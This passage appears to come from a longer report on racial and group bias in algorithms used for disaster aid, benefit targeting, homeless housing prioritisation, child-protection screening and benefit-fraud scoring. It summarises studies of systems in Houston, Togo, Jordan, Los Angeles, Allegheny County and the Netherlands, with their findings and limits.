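| Attribute | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall social vulnerability | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.001 |
| Socioeconomic status | 1.006 | 1.006 | 1.002 |
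| Household composition and disability | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.021 |
| Minority status and language | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.002 |
| Housing and transport | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.116 |
| No computer or device | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| No internet | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| Mobile data plan | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.001 |
| Smartphone | 1.006 | 1.005 | 1.001 |

Almost every ratio was very close to 1. The largest deviation, 1.116 for housing and transport, was below the threshold. Mihunov and colleagues rejected their hypothesis that the model would be unfair to vulnerable and poorly connected areas.

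To check that their method could detect bias, the researchers applied it to a well-known dataset of Boston house prices. The independence ratio for the variable based on the share of Black residents was 11.45, and it was still 9.87 after they removed the sensitive variables from the model. The method can therefore detect strong bias, but the Boston model explained 88% of the variation in prices. A weak model like the one for Harvey may pass a fairness test because its predictions contain little information. For example, a model that predicted the same request rate everywhere would satisfy independence and separation perfectly but be useless to rescuers.

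### What the Harvey test could not detect

The three criteria compare predictions with recorded requests, but some people who needed rescue never made one. In the invented flood, 40 households are stranded in each neighbourhood, but 20 requests come from A and only 4 from B. A model that predicts those requests correctly satisfies separation and sufficiency. It fails independence, but an auditor who saw only the requests could not tell whether B had fewer stranded people or fewer people who asked for help.

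In Houston, the model satisfied independence, meaning it made similar predictions for more and less vulnerable areas. But Mihunov and colleagues assumed that vulnerable communities would have more people in need of rescue. If they were right, similar predictions would underestimate the need in those communities.

The test also left out the areas most likely to reveal the problem, which is another case of selective labels. Only 534 of the 3,017 block groups had recorded requests, and the team trained the model on 531 of those. Some of the other areas had stayed dry, but three counties north of the city flooded badly and produced few requests. The team also found few or no requests from many socially vulnerable areas.

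Some of the evidence suggests that fewer people were missing from the data than one might expect. Many requests came from vulnerable areas with limited access to smartphones or the internet, probably because relatives elsewhere posted on behalf of older or disabled people. The model also predicted more requests in areas where fewer households had a computer. But the measure of minority status combined the share of minority residents with the share who spoke little English, so the result is weak evidence about any one ethnic group.

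A better test would measure need without relying on requests. Mihunov and colleagues suggest estimating it from indirect indicators. They had mapped flood depth in each area but did not use it in the model. An auditor could compare the number of requests from equally flooded areas with different demographics, or ask residents after the disaster whether they had needed rescue.

### Judging damage from the air

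Aerial images can reveal damage in places that send no requests for help. But a model trained on images from one place may make more mistakes in another. If it learned to recognise damage on detached houses with tiled roofs, for example, it might mistake an intact roof of patched metal sheets for a damaged one, or overlook serious damage to a mobile home. Lee, Comes and colleagues warn that differences in building quality could lead a model to over- or underestimate damage in a new region, and money could go to the wrong places as a result. A minority community would be at risk of these errors if its housing differed from the housing in the training images.

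*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes the first system to assess buildings in drone images during federally declared disasters in the United States. Drone teams at recent disasters had delivered up to 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts could inspect in time. The researchers had 130 people label the damage to 21,716 buildings from ten disasters. They trained eight models on data from six of the disasters and tested them on the other four to see how well they would work in a new disaster.

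The best model did much better than chance but still made many mistakes. Its macro F1 score was 0.554, while random guessing scored 0.175 on this test and a perfect model would score 1. Macro F1 combines the share of buildings in each damage category that a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category, averaged over all categories.

During Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, an AI system assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. Practical problems made it less accurate, especially building outlines on the map that did not always line up with the images. This misalignment reduced performance by at least 39% until staff corrected the outlines by hand.

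Manzini and colleagues did not test whether the model made more mistakes in some communities than in others. The deployment gave them little chance to do so, because all the buildings the model assessed during the two hurricanes were in rural residential parts of three Florida counties. The researchers acknowledge that unfamiliar conditions could worsen the unequal effects of disasters, and call human oversight "the only practical safeguard" for now. Members of the team checked every result before emergency managers received it, but the team says this arrangement cannot last because researchers will not be available at every disaster.

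Checking the model's results can correct wrong labels, but it can't reveal damage in a neighbourhood that no drone has photographed. Emergency managers choose where drones fly, partly by using official flood maps, and the researchers did not study whether those choices were biased. The agencies may not ask for such tests either. When the team trained 91 disaster practitioners, they asked only one question about how well the model had performed in evaluation.

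After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, the charity GiveDirectly used damage estimates to decide where to offer cash. Communications of the ACM's *Using Algorithms to Deliver Disaster Aid* explains that a Google tool estimated damage from satellite images, and another combined the results with data on poverty. People trained the first tool by labelling images of hundreds of buildings in the disaster area, which should make it less likely to misjudge unfamiliar housing.

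GiveDirectly then offered $700 each to nearly 3,500 people through an app for managing food stamps. About 900 had accepted by October 2022. The app let the charity reach people on low incomes quickly, but it excluded anyone who did not use it, including poor residents without food stamps. In an earlier trial in Puerto Rico, fewer than 200 of 700 people responded, and the charity suspected that many thought the message was a scam. The article does not report whether take-up or errors differed between ethnic groups.

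### Togo's pandemic payments

In April 2020 the government of Togo launched Novissi, which paid people through their mobile phones during COVID-19 lockdowns. The country had no register of household incomes, and its latest census was nine years old. The programme first paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé. To extend it to the rural poor, the government worked with GiveDirectly and researchers to choose recipients. They used a wealth map based on satellite images to find the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. A model then used phone records to estimate which subscribers in those cantons were poorest.

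To train the model, the researchers surveyed 8,915 phone users about their possessions and living conditions, and matched the answers to their phone records. Useful signs of poverty included where people made calls, how much they called at night, and their use of mobile data and mobile money. The programme could afford to pay 29% of the people who registered in the chosen cantons, so it selected those with the lowest estimated wealth.

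The model missed 53% of the poorest 29% of phone users. This error rate is high, but the other methods available to the government would have missed between 59% and 78%. In a simulated national programme, the phone model missed 50%, while a proxy means test, which estimates a household's income from facts such as its housing and possessions, missed 37%. Togo did not have the data to run a proxy means test.

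Aiken, Bellue and colleagues also tested the simulated national programme for bias by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They compared the share of each group that the model selected with the share that was truly among the poorest 29%. Then they checked whether the model consistently ranked members of a group as richer or poorer than they were.

The researchers found small differences between groups, but the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men or create significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic or religious groups. No method treated all groups equally. Paying everyone in the poorest areas produced the largest disparities, perhaps because ethnic groups are unevenly spread across the country. In this respect, the model appears to have been fairer than the simpler method.

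The test has two important limits. The team used the earlier national survey, which had details of the head of each household, because the phone survey for the actual rural programme had not collected all the necessary information about respondents. They could also include only the 4,171 of 6,171 households whose phone numbers matched active phone records, so the result does not measure bias against people without phones.

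Suppose the model finds half of poor phone owners, among both men and women. If phone ownership among the rural poor matches the rural average, the model will reach about 36% of poor rural men but 17% of poor rural women, because fewer of the women own phones. An audit restricted to phone owners would show no difference between men and women. The same could happen to an ethnic minority with few phones, but the study does not report phone ownership by ethnicity.

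The model was only one of several barriers to receiving money, as the researchers' estimates for the rural programme show.

| Requirement | Estimated share who met it |
|---|---|
| Registered to vote | 83–98% of adults |
| Had access to a phone and SIM card | 50–85% |
| Had used the SIM card recently enough to have a score | 72–97% |
| Tried to register for the programme | 35–46% |
| Completed the registration | 72% of those who tried |
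| Identified by the model as poor | 47% of the poorest |

These shares cannot be multiplied, because one person may face several barriers. But improving the model would not help people who never heard of the programme or could not read the instructions. Successful applicants needed four attempts on average to register.

### Satellite maps of poverty

The wealth map used to choose Togo's cantons was made with a model that estimates poverty from satellite images. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) tested such models in ten countries, including India, Nigeria and the United States. They trained each model on survey data from three-quarters of a country's regions, then compared its predictions with the survey results for the rest.

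The maps ranked regions fairly well across whole countries, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.83 (1 is a perfect ranking). The correlations were 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas. The models seem to rely heavily on distinguishing urban from rural areas, which works when towns are rich and villages poor but is less useful for finding the poorest districts of a city.

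The researchers then simulated programmes that gave aid to the poorest fifth of regions. In eight countries, rural areas tended to receive 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than they would have if officials had known each region's true wealth. Uncertain predictions tend towards the average, so poor rural areas looked richer than they were. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received 2 to 3 percentage points too much. Wealth is less closely tied to urbanisation in those two countries, and the models probably failed to identify poor people in built-up areas.

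The study focused on urban and rural areas rather than comparing ethnic or religious groups, partly because race and religion are often linked to where people live. A minority concentrated in poor city districts might therefore be disadvantaged in one country, and a rural minority in another.

Setting separate thresholds for urban and rural areas brought the simulated aid close to the correct division when officials already knew which areas were urban, but it did not help when the researchers had to infer that from the satellite images too. Other researchers have tried making the correction during training, in a model for flood aid in Bangladesh.

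### Who counts as a household member in Jordan

Jordan's Takaful programme gives cash to poor families, and the government used it to distribute emergency payments during the pandemic. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) examines how the programme selects recipients. The National Aid Fund, which runs it, combines each application with data from 37 government bodies. The Fund first removes households that do not meet basic conditions, such as having a Jordanian head. An algorithm then uses 57 indicators to rank the rest by estimated poverty. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

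The clearest evidence of bias is in how the algorithm counts household members. Larger families are more likely to qualify, but the algorithm counts only Jordanian citizens. A Jordanian woman married to a foreigner cannot pass her citizenship to her husband or their children on the same terms as a Jordanian man, so the algorithm counts her household as one person.

Suppose a woman, her foreign husband and their four children live on 300 dinars a month, or 50 dinars each. If only the woman is a recognised member of the household, a formula that divides income by recognised members would give 300 dinars per person. The fund has not published its exact formula, but under its rules the family may rank as less poor than it is, and receive a smaller payment if it qualifies. The government may reserve aid for households headed by citizens, but that does not justify undercounting the people in them.

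Eligibility rules can also exclude a minority before any ranking takes place, as happened with the emergency payments. In the first round, Jordanian women married to foreigners and stateless Palestinians with temporary Jordanian passports could receive money. The next round, which began in December 2020, was only for Jordanian households.

Other indicators may be unreliable measures of wealth. The algorithm can treat high electricity use as a sign that a family is better off, but poor families may use more because their homes are badly insulated or their appliances are old. The report does not show that this affects one ethnic group more than another.

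The fund replied that the indicators measure several aspects of poverty and that most of them could not exclude a household alone. The exceptions are owning a car less than five years old and owning a business worth at least 3,000 dinars. The fund also gives some priority to households headed by women. The World Bank, which helped finance the programme, called it one of Jordan's most cost-effective ways of reducing poverty and said the bank was helping the fund refine the algorithm. The fund refused to release the full list of indicators and their weights, saying they changed constantly.

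Human Rights Watch based its findings on 70 interviews and on documents. It did not choose the applicants at random or calculate how many eligible families the algorithm missed. It therefore has weak evidence of how many people the rules harm, but its evidence of what the rules say is strong because the fund explained many of them itself. It recommends replacing the ranking with universal benefits for groups such as children and older people. That would remove errors in estimating poverty, although a benefit reserved for citizens would still exclude stateless residents.

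### Emergency calls and dispatch

A program that analyses emergency calls must first recognise the caller's words. If it makes more mistakes with some accents, dialects or languages, it may fail to alert the call-taker to a heart attack. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University published a test of five commercial speech recognition systems on recorded interviews. On average, the systems made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. None of the recordings were emergency calls, and speech recognition has changed a lot since then, so we cannot infer from these figures how large the gap would be in a call centre today.

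Even a perfect transcript may be harder for a language model to interpret if it is not in English. Van der Boor and van der Boor (2026), in *The humanitarian AI paradox*, cite a psychiatric study in which an open model made less accurate diagnoses and invented more information when given Korean clinical notes than when given their English translations. They found no evaluations of such tools in mental health care during humanitarian crises, although 70% of aid workers in one survey said they used AI every week.

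Dispatch systems may also use past calls to predict where ambulances will be needed. If members of a minority avoid calling because they fear the police or expect a language barrier, the system will underestimate their need and may station ambulances farther away. Slower responses could then discourage them further from calling, creating a feedback loop. This risk is plausible, but neither it nor the gap in speech recognition proves that a dispatch system in use has given minority callers a slower response.

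Bahamazava's economic model explores what such a bias would cost. It rates the quality of the data for each group and the fairness of the algorithm on scales from just above 0 to 1. The bias factor is then

bias factor = 1 / (data quality × algorithmic fairness).

The model divides a group's ideal resources by this bias factor and multiplies its ideal response time by it. If data quality is 0.8 and fairness is 0.9, the factor is about 1.39. A group that should have ten ambulances and an eight-minute response would get the equivalent of 7.2 ambulances and wait about 11 minutes.

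These delays follow from the model's assumptions, including that no group ever receives more than its ideal share. In a real city, an ambulance wrongly kept away from one district would usually be available to another, so bias would help some people as well as harm others. Bahamazava acknowledges that the model needs testing against real data. An ambulance service could do this by comparing response times for equally urgent calls from different communities, before and after it introduced an AI system.

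## Are risk scores for housing and child protection biased against minority clients?

Most US communities have far more homeless people than places in subsidised housing. Since 2012 the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development has required the communities it funds to assess people in a standard way and give priority to the most vulnerable. For years the most common tool for this was the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), a questionnaire that two consulting groups, OrgCode and Community Solutions, created in 2013. It is a point system and uses no machine learning.

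### How answers become a priority score

In Los Angeles, case managers asked 35 questions, many of them intimate, and added up the points for a score between 0 and 17. For example, someone who had taken an ambulance four or more times in the past six months got one point, according to The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Black and Latino People*, an investigation published with the Los Angeles Times. When a home became vacant, staff looked for people who met the building's criteria, such as being a veteran, and generally started with those who had scored 17, 16 or 15.

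The total also leads to a recommendation. According to *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019), a single adult with 0 to 3 points gets no housing help. A score of 4 to 7 leads to rapid rehousing (a short-term subsidy), and a score of 8 or more leads to permanent supportive housing, which is long-term and includes support services. The difference matters because people with short-term subsidies are more likely to become homeless again.

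A hypothetical client sleeps in a tent and has been homeless for over a year. She has taken an ambulance four times in six months, was recently beaten up and has no regular activities that she enjoys. She lost her home when a relationship ended, was thrown out of an earlier flat because of her drinking, and has stopped taking her medication. Each of these eight facts adds a point, and her score of 8 qualifies her for permanent supportive housing. If she doesn't mention the drinking and the medication, she scores 6 and is recommended for a short-term subsidy.

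The score therefore depends on how much people are willing to tell a stranger. Chantel Jones, a Black woman who lived in a shelter in Los Angeles, at first scored too low for housing. She took the survey again with a case manager she trusted more, spoke openly about her drinking and mental health, and got a higher score. About a year after that, she moved into a studio apartment. Clients like Jones could not easily know that admitting problems would help them, because case managers were instructed not to reveal the score or how it worked. An assessor in Minnesota quoted by Wilkey and colleagues said staff used to advise people to appear free of problems to get into a programme, but now needed them to be completely honest.

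A group's scores will be lower if distrust makes its members disclose less than others do. Dennis Culhane, who studies homelessness at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Markup that Black people may be more hesitant to describe their history with doctors or the police. This is plausible, but Wilkey and colleagues note that earlier research on under-reporting had not directly examined race. Interviewers can also push scores up. A staff member in Los Angeles described case managers who were "notorious" for giving all their clients a 17.

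### Lower scores for Black and Latino clients

The Markup obtained more than 130,000 surveys from the Los Angeles area, dating back to 2016. White people reached the highest priority group more often than Black people in every year. The gap was widest in the version of the survey for people under 25.

| Share in the highest priority group, 2021 | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 67% | 56% | 46% |
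| 25 and older | 39% | 35% | 33% |

The effect of these scores on who got a home is less clear. A 2018 report by the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority found that Black people were slightly overrepresented in its permanent housing programmes compared with their share of the homeless population, while Latino people were slightly underrepresented. But the authority's data also counted people who found housing on their own, so they cannot show whether the scores delayed or prevented placements.

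Wilkey and colleagues found a similar gap in scores in assessments from 2014 to 2018 in Portland, Oregon; Roanoke, Virginia; and Seattle and Tacoma, Washington. The main results combine all but Tacoma, which used a modified tool. Among single adults, 63.4% of white people and 57.9% of people of colour scored high enough for permanent supportive housing, a relative difference of about a tenth. The odds ratio was 0.76, which means that people of colour had 24% lower odds of a high score. The report wrongly describes them as 32% less likely to get one. Among families, the combined data showed no significant difference in high scores.

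The study also shows which questions produced the gap. The VI-SPDAT groups its questions into 16 topics, and among single adults, race predicted the answers to 11. White people were more likely to score on eight, including substance use, mental health and medication. People of colour were more likely to score on three: sleeping outdoors, lacking meaningful daily activities and being unable to meet basic needs such as washing. Wilkey and colleagues suggest that some questions suit white clients' lives better. For example, people get a point if they say family or friends caused their eviction, but Black people may have closer family networks and be less inclined to blame relatives or friends.

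A gap in scores would be justified if white clients really were more vulnerable. Wilkey and colleagues did not follow people after the survey, so their study cannot rule this out.

### Are the lower scores a bias?

To test that possibility, researchers need to know what happened to people after they were assessed. The CESTTRR team's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) reports a three-year project on the Los Angeles survey. The researchers linked 71,747 assessments of 54,543 people to county records for the following two years. After consulting people who had been homeless and staff who worked with them, they defined vulnerability as having at least one adverse event: an emergency visit or stay in a county hospital, a psychiatric crisis, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosis of substance use disorder, or death.

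By this measure, the VI-SPDAT barely worked for anyone. Its AUC was 0.54, when guessing would give 0.5.

It was also worse at recognising vulnerable Black and Latino people. Among people who went on to have an adverse event, the average predicted risk was about 46% for white people, but 5.9 percentage points lower for Black people and 3.2 points lower for Latino people.

Unequal base rates can produce such a gap even in a calibrated score, as Kleinberg's theorem shows. But the CESTTRR team reports that Black and Latino clients generally scored lower than white clients even when they were more likely to have an adverse event, and the survey's purpose cannot justify that. The test has a weakness, because it counts jail bookings as adverse events. If the police arrest Black homeless people more readily than white ones for the same behaviour, the records exaggerate Black clients' vulnerability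 and therefore the survey's bias.

The team then built a replacement from the same data. A version designed only for accuracy reached an AUC of 0.64 but still favoured white clients. Adjusting it to treat groups more equally lowered the AUC to 0.60 and narrowed the gaps to 0.7 points for Black clients and 0.2 points for Latino clients. The adjusted model needed only nine questions, but community members asked for others to be put back, which brought the total to 19. Of the 10% of people ranked highest by the new scoring, 57% had an adverse event, compared with 49% of those ranked highest by the old scoring.

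### Replacing the interview with records

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, went further and replaced most interviews with a score based on government records. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) studied the change. Until 2020, the county had used the VI-SPDAT, a 45-minute interview. Former clients complained that it could bring back traumatic experiences, and the county's own analysis found that it did not identify the people at greatest risk.

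The new tool, the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), uses three machine-learning models. Each predicts one event in the 12 months after the assessment:

- a stay in jail;
- a hospital stay for mental health or substance use, paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes;
- four or more emergency department visits paid for by Medicaid.

The models use records from child welfare, the courts, the jail, health care, homelessness services and other sources, but do not use race. Each model gives a score from 1 to 20. The county sorts these scores into bands, adds them up and divides the totals into ten equal groups to give a final score from 1 to 10.

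Cheng and colleagues analysed 6,542 assessments of single adults between January 2018 and March 2022. For assessments made before the county introduced the AHA score, they calculated what the score would have been. A person counted as "served" if a housing provider enrolled them, which did not guarantee a home.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score, before the change | 7.5 | 8.4 |
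| Average AHA score, calculated for the same period | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Average AHA score, after the change | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Served before the change | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Served after the change | 19.5% | 23.3% |

Before the change, Black and white clients with the same VI-SPDAT score were equally likely to be served, so Black clients' lower scores appear to have contributed to their lower service rate. The AHA gave the two groups similar scores, and staff followed it, so people with high AHA scores became much more likely to be served. But the racial gap in services was 3.1 percentage points before the change and 3.8 after it, and the statistical models gave no evidence that the AHA had reduced it.

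### Why the gap in services remained

A fallback survey called the Alt-AHA, a shorter set of VI-SPDAT questions, is part of the explanation. Staff must give it to anyone whose county record is less than 90 days old, who has recently arrived or has not lived in the county consistently, or who is fleeing domestic violence. The person then keeps whichever score is higher. For example, a newcomer with an AHA score of 3 and a survey score of 7 joins the waiting list with a 7, while someone with a long county record and an AHA score of 3 will usually not take the survey and stays at 3.

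White clients took the survey about twice as often as Black clients (24.5% against 11.8%), largely because the county's records on white clients were less complete. Among survey takers, providers served 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients. These figures imply that providers served about 21% of the remaining white clients and 20% of the remaining Black clients, so most of the gap in service came from survey takers.

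Giving the survey to more Black clients would not necessarily help, because Black clients who took it were served less often than those who did not. Eligibility rules may account for some of this. A high score only helps a person who qualifies for a vacant place, and many places are open only to people who are chronically homeless, disabled or veterans. White clients were somewhat more likely to be chronically homeless (38.6% against 35.4%) and to have a disability, while Black clients were more likely to be veterans.

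When Cheng and colleagues adjusted for these factors, the estimated racial difference among people who took the survey hardly shrank. It was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the estimate became less certain, with only 399 such assessments. The rules may therefore explain only a little of the difference. Other steps could also matter, such as the rule that removes people from the waiting list if staff cannot reach them every 45 days and they are not in a shelter or outreach programme.

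The study has two further limits. The county introduced the AHA in August 2020, when the pandemic was also changing who received housing. The research team was also not fully independent, because Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of the AHA and Alexandra Chouldechova, who proved the theorem about COMPAS, gave feedback on its methods. They disclosed this, and their main finding does not favor the tool. The county was still using the AHA in January 2026, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

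### What Los Angeles has done since

Los Angeles first reduced the weight of the score. Under the Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023), staff rank people mainly by how long they have been homeless or enrolled in a programme. But adults need a score of at least 8 to be considered, unless staff put them forward after discussing their case. A biased score can do as much harm when used as a threshold as when used for ranking, and the CESTTRR team had advised against using its new score as a cut-off for eligibility. The guidance also requires adults to have identification and proof of their social security number on file, which could be a new barrier for some.

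The county then adopted the 19-question survey as the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT). Los Angeles County's *A Path to Equity* (2025) announced staff training for that year, including how to build rapport before asking the questions. It also announced an evaluation of whether the new scores are fairer to people of colour. Training continued in April 2026, when Los Angeles County's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) described the LA HAT as replacing the VI-SPDAT for adults.

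That evaluation is important because the new survey's points and promising figures both come from past VI-SPDAT answers, and community members then reworded most of the questions. If people now answer more openly, the accuracy and the racial gaps may both change. In a pilot with 49 clients, one case manager learned new things about people they had worked with for over a year. The LA HAT also leaves out people under 25, who have their own survey and had the widest gap in The Markup's analysis. The CESTTRR team recommended a separate project to revise that survey.

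### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County also scores families reported to its child protection hotline for suspected abuse or neglect. A call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which gives the family a score from 1 to 20. According to *AI Mismatches* (2025), the model predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years.

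The score comes from hundreds of pieces of data about the children and adults named in the report, including their previous involvement with child welfare and any criminal history. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), screeners already had access to these records but found it hard to use so much information systematically. The screener still makes the decision, though guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores. In December 2018, the county introduced a second version with a new algorithm and data sources (Allegheny County DHS, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2019).

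### The critics' case

The most detailed criticism is *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They argue that seemingly technical choices were policy decisions, and object to three of them.

The way the tool groups scores can make large families look riskier. The county shows screeners a single score for the household, based on the child with the highest risk. Suppose each child has a 15% chance of a score of 18 or more. A family with one child has a 15% chance of a high score, while a family with four children would have a 48% chance if the children's scores were independent. Siblings share parents and records, so the real effect is smaller, but it would still put a group with larger families at a disadvantage.

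The audit also criticises the use of records from the criminal justice and mental health systems, which hold more information about some groups than others. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) summarises a related argument from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, that such tools draw too heavily on data about the poor. Gerchick and colleagues also object to variables that parents cannot change. A record of time in jail or a mental health crisis years ago can still raise a family's score, even if the parent has since recovered.

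Another problem is that the model's training label is foster care placement, which officials and judges decide, so the model learns to predict their decisions as well as danger to the child. In a hypothetical example, a hotline receives reports about 1,000 children in each of two groups, A and B, and 100 children in each group are in serious danger. Officials remove 80 of these 100 in both groups. They also remove 20 children who are not in serious danger from group A, and 60 from group B. The placement rates are 10% and 14%, so a model that predicts placement accurately will give group B higher scores on average, although the danger is the same. An auditor who compares the scores with placements will find the scores calibrated.

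This example shows how a bias could arise, not that officials in Allegheny County behave this way. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites more direct evidence from a study which found that decisions based on the AFST alone would have been racially biased, and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding the tool.

Critics also question how the county consulted the public. The county considered community engagement a priority and held six meetings about the project. But *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) points out that the outside participants named in the county's process evaluation were mostly professionals, such as service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, rather than families the tool would score.

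### The reply of the county and the developers

The county mainly argues that the tool protects children by making decisions more accurate and consistent. Without the score, screeners would still see the records behind it, such as a parent's criminal history, but each would weigh them in their own way, and nobody could easily check whether they did so fairly. A model can at least be tested, and the developers told the Associated Press that they make their models public.

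The developers have also tried to answer the objection about the label. In 2020, Vaithianathan, who led the development of the AFST and the AHA, and her colleagues reported that children with the highest scores had more hospital visits for injuries than children with low scores. Child protection officials do not decide who gets injured, so this is good evidence that the score partly reflects real danger. It does not show whether the score is racially biased. To test that, an auditor would need to compare injury rates among Black and white children with the same score. If the Black children had fewer injuries, the score would be overstating their risk.

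The county has also commissioned unusually thorough reviews of the tool. Its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes an ethical analysis done before the launch and later evaluations by a consulting firm and a researcher at Stanford University. These reviews make the tool easier to judge than most, but they cannot justify particular choices, such as using the highest score in a household. The county would need to show that each choice protects enough children to outweigh the extra investigations it causes.

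The score may also influence fewer decisions than either side assumes. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match such scores.

### The federal inquiry and the tool's present status

The Associated Press (2023) reported that several people filed civil rights complaints about the AFST in autumn 2022 after US Justice Department lawyers encouraged them to. The department was investigating whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups. Some parents feared that it had, including Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who have developmental disabilities and whose baby daughter was placed in foster care.

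The Justice Department does not appear to have announced a result. The county's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as in use.

### When the same records help and harm

The AHA and the AFST both draw on the county's central data warehouse, but a high score has opposite consequences in the two systems.

| | Housing (AHA) | Child protection (AFST) |
|---|---|---|
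| What the model predicts | Jail, psychiatric hospital stays, frequent emergency visits | Foster care within two years |
| Effect of a high score | Priority for housing | Encouragement to investigate the family |
| Harm if the score is too low | A vulnerable person may miss out on housing | A child may be left in danger |
| Harm if the score is too high | Someone in greater need may wait longer | A family may face a needless investigation |

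A mother's records of jail and psychiatric crises may help her get housing if she becomes homeless, but they may also lead to an investigation if a neighbour reports her. Parents who use private services leave fewer such records.

The same imbalance in records could therefore help Black clients in housing and harm them in child protection. The housing data offer some evidence of the benefit. The county held more complete records on Black clients than on white ones, and Black clients ranked higher relative to white clients under the AHA than under the interview. If heavier policing explains part of this, an injustice in the jail records helped them. The LA HAT also counts police detention towards priority. In the version that the CESTTRR team published, being detained by the police for more than 24 hours in the past six months earned five points, more than any other answer.

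The second half is less certain. The study of AFST-only decisions is consistent with it, but nobody seems to have compared the two scores for the same people. The benefit in housing was also limited, because higher scores for Black clients did not narrow the gap in services.

The county treats having too few records differently from having too many. In housing, it recognised that a person with a short file may still have a serious need, so it added a survey that can raise a person's score but never lower it. In child protection, the corresponding error is that a long file can overstate the danger to a child. A similar safeguard would let a family's present circumstances lower its score, but this would be riskier than the housing rule because a mistake could leave a child in danger. Using the same data to offer help is safer. The county does this with another model, Hello Baby, which *AI Mismatches*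 contrasts with the AFST because it directs families to early support instead of responding to an allegation.

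## What happened when governments scored benefit claimants for fraud?

Several governments have scored benefit claimants for fraud risk or vetted them automatically. Claimants with high scores face scrutiny and sometimes lose a payment that their household lives on. Outsiders have been able to compare how different ethnic groups were treated in only some of these systems.

| System | How it selects people | What outsiders compared |
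|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits, from 2013 | Points learned from past applications | Selection by origin |
| Rotterdam welfare, 2017–2021 | Learned model | Scores of claimants with different characteristics |
| French family benefits | Learned model | Scores by income and family situation |
| Swedish benefit for parents of sick children | Learned model | Selection and errors by foreign background |
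| South Africa's relief grant, from 2020 | Fixed rules and database checks | Nothing by ethnic group |

### How the Dutch model chose parents

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for working and studying parents. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the benefit covers up to 96% of the cost for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The tax authorities pay the money in advance and calculate the exact entitlement afterwards, so even honest parents may have to return some of it.

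From 2011 the Dutch government took an increasingly hard line on benefit fraud. In *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), an interview published by the University of Amsterdam, the AI professor Sennay Ghebreab says that incidents such as the "Bulgarian fraud" affair of 2013 hardened public attitudes further. In that affair, gangs claimed Dutch benefits for Bulgarians who did not live in the Netherlands.

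The tax authorities introduced their risk classification model in the same year. Its developers compared past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and used several dozen risk factors, each with its own weight. A new application received points for every factor it met, and the total was its risk score. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, and the parents' payments stopped. The civil servant could label a parent a fraudster but received no explanation of the score. The model was also partly self-learning, so it could adjust to new results without a programmer changing it.

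One of the model's risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". If two parents' applications differed only in citizenship, the parent without Dutch citizenship got the higher score. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, and it is hard to see how the distinction could hold, since a parent's answer to the question changed the score. An agency may need to know an applicant's nationality or residence status to decide whether they qualify for a benefit, but the model used citizenship to estimate how likely the applicant was to have made an incorrect claim.

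Officials also selected people by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. They called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

### How a missing signature became a ruinous debt

Parents the model selected had to send in more evidence. Many asked what was missing or wrong, but the tax authorities refused to tell them. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own share of the costs, was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything the family had received and stop all future payments.

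Another rule determined which families could repay in instalments. If officials had labelled parents as fraudsters, and the parents had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether this was true. Parents with that record had to repay the whole sum at once.

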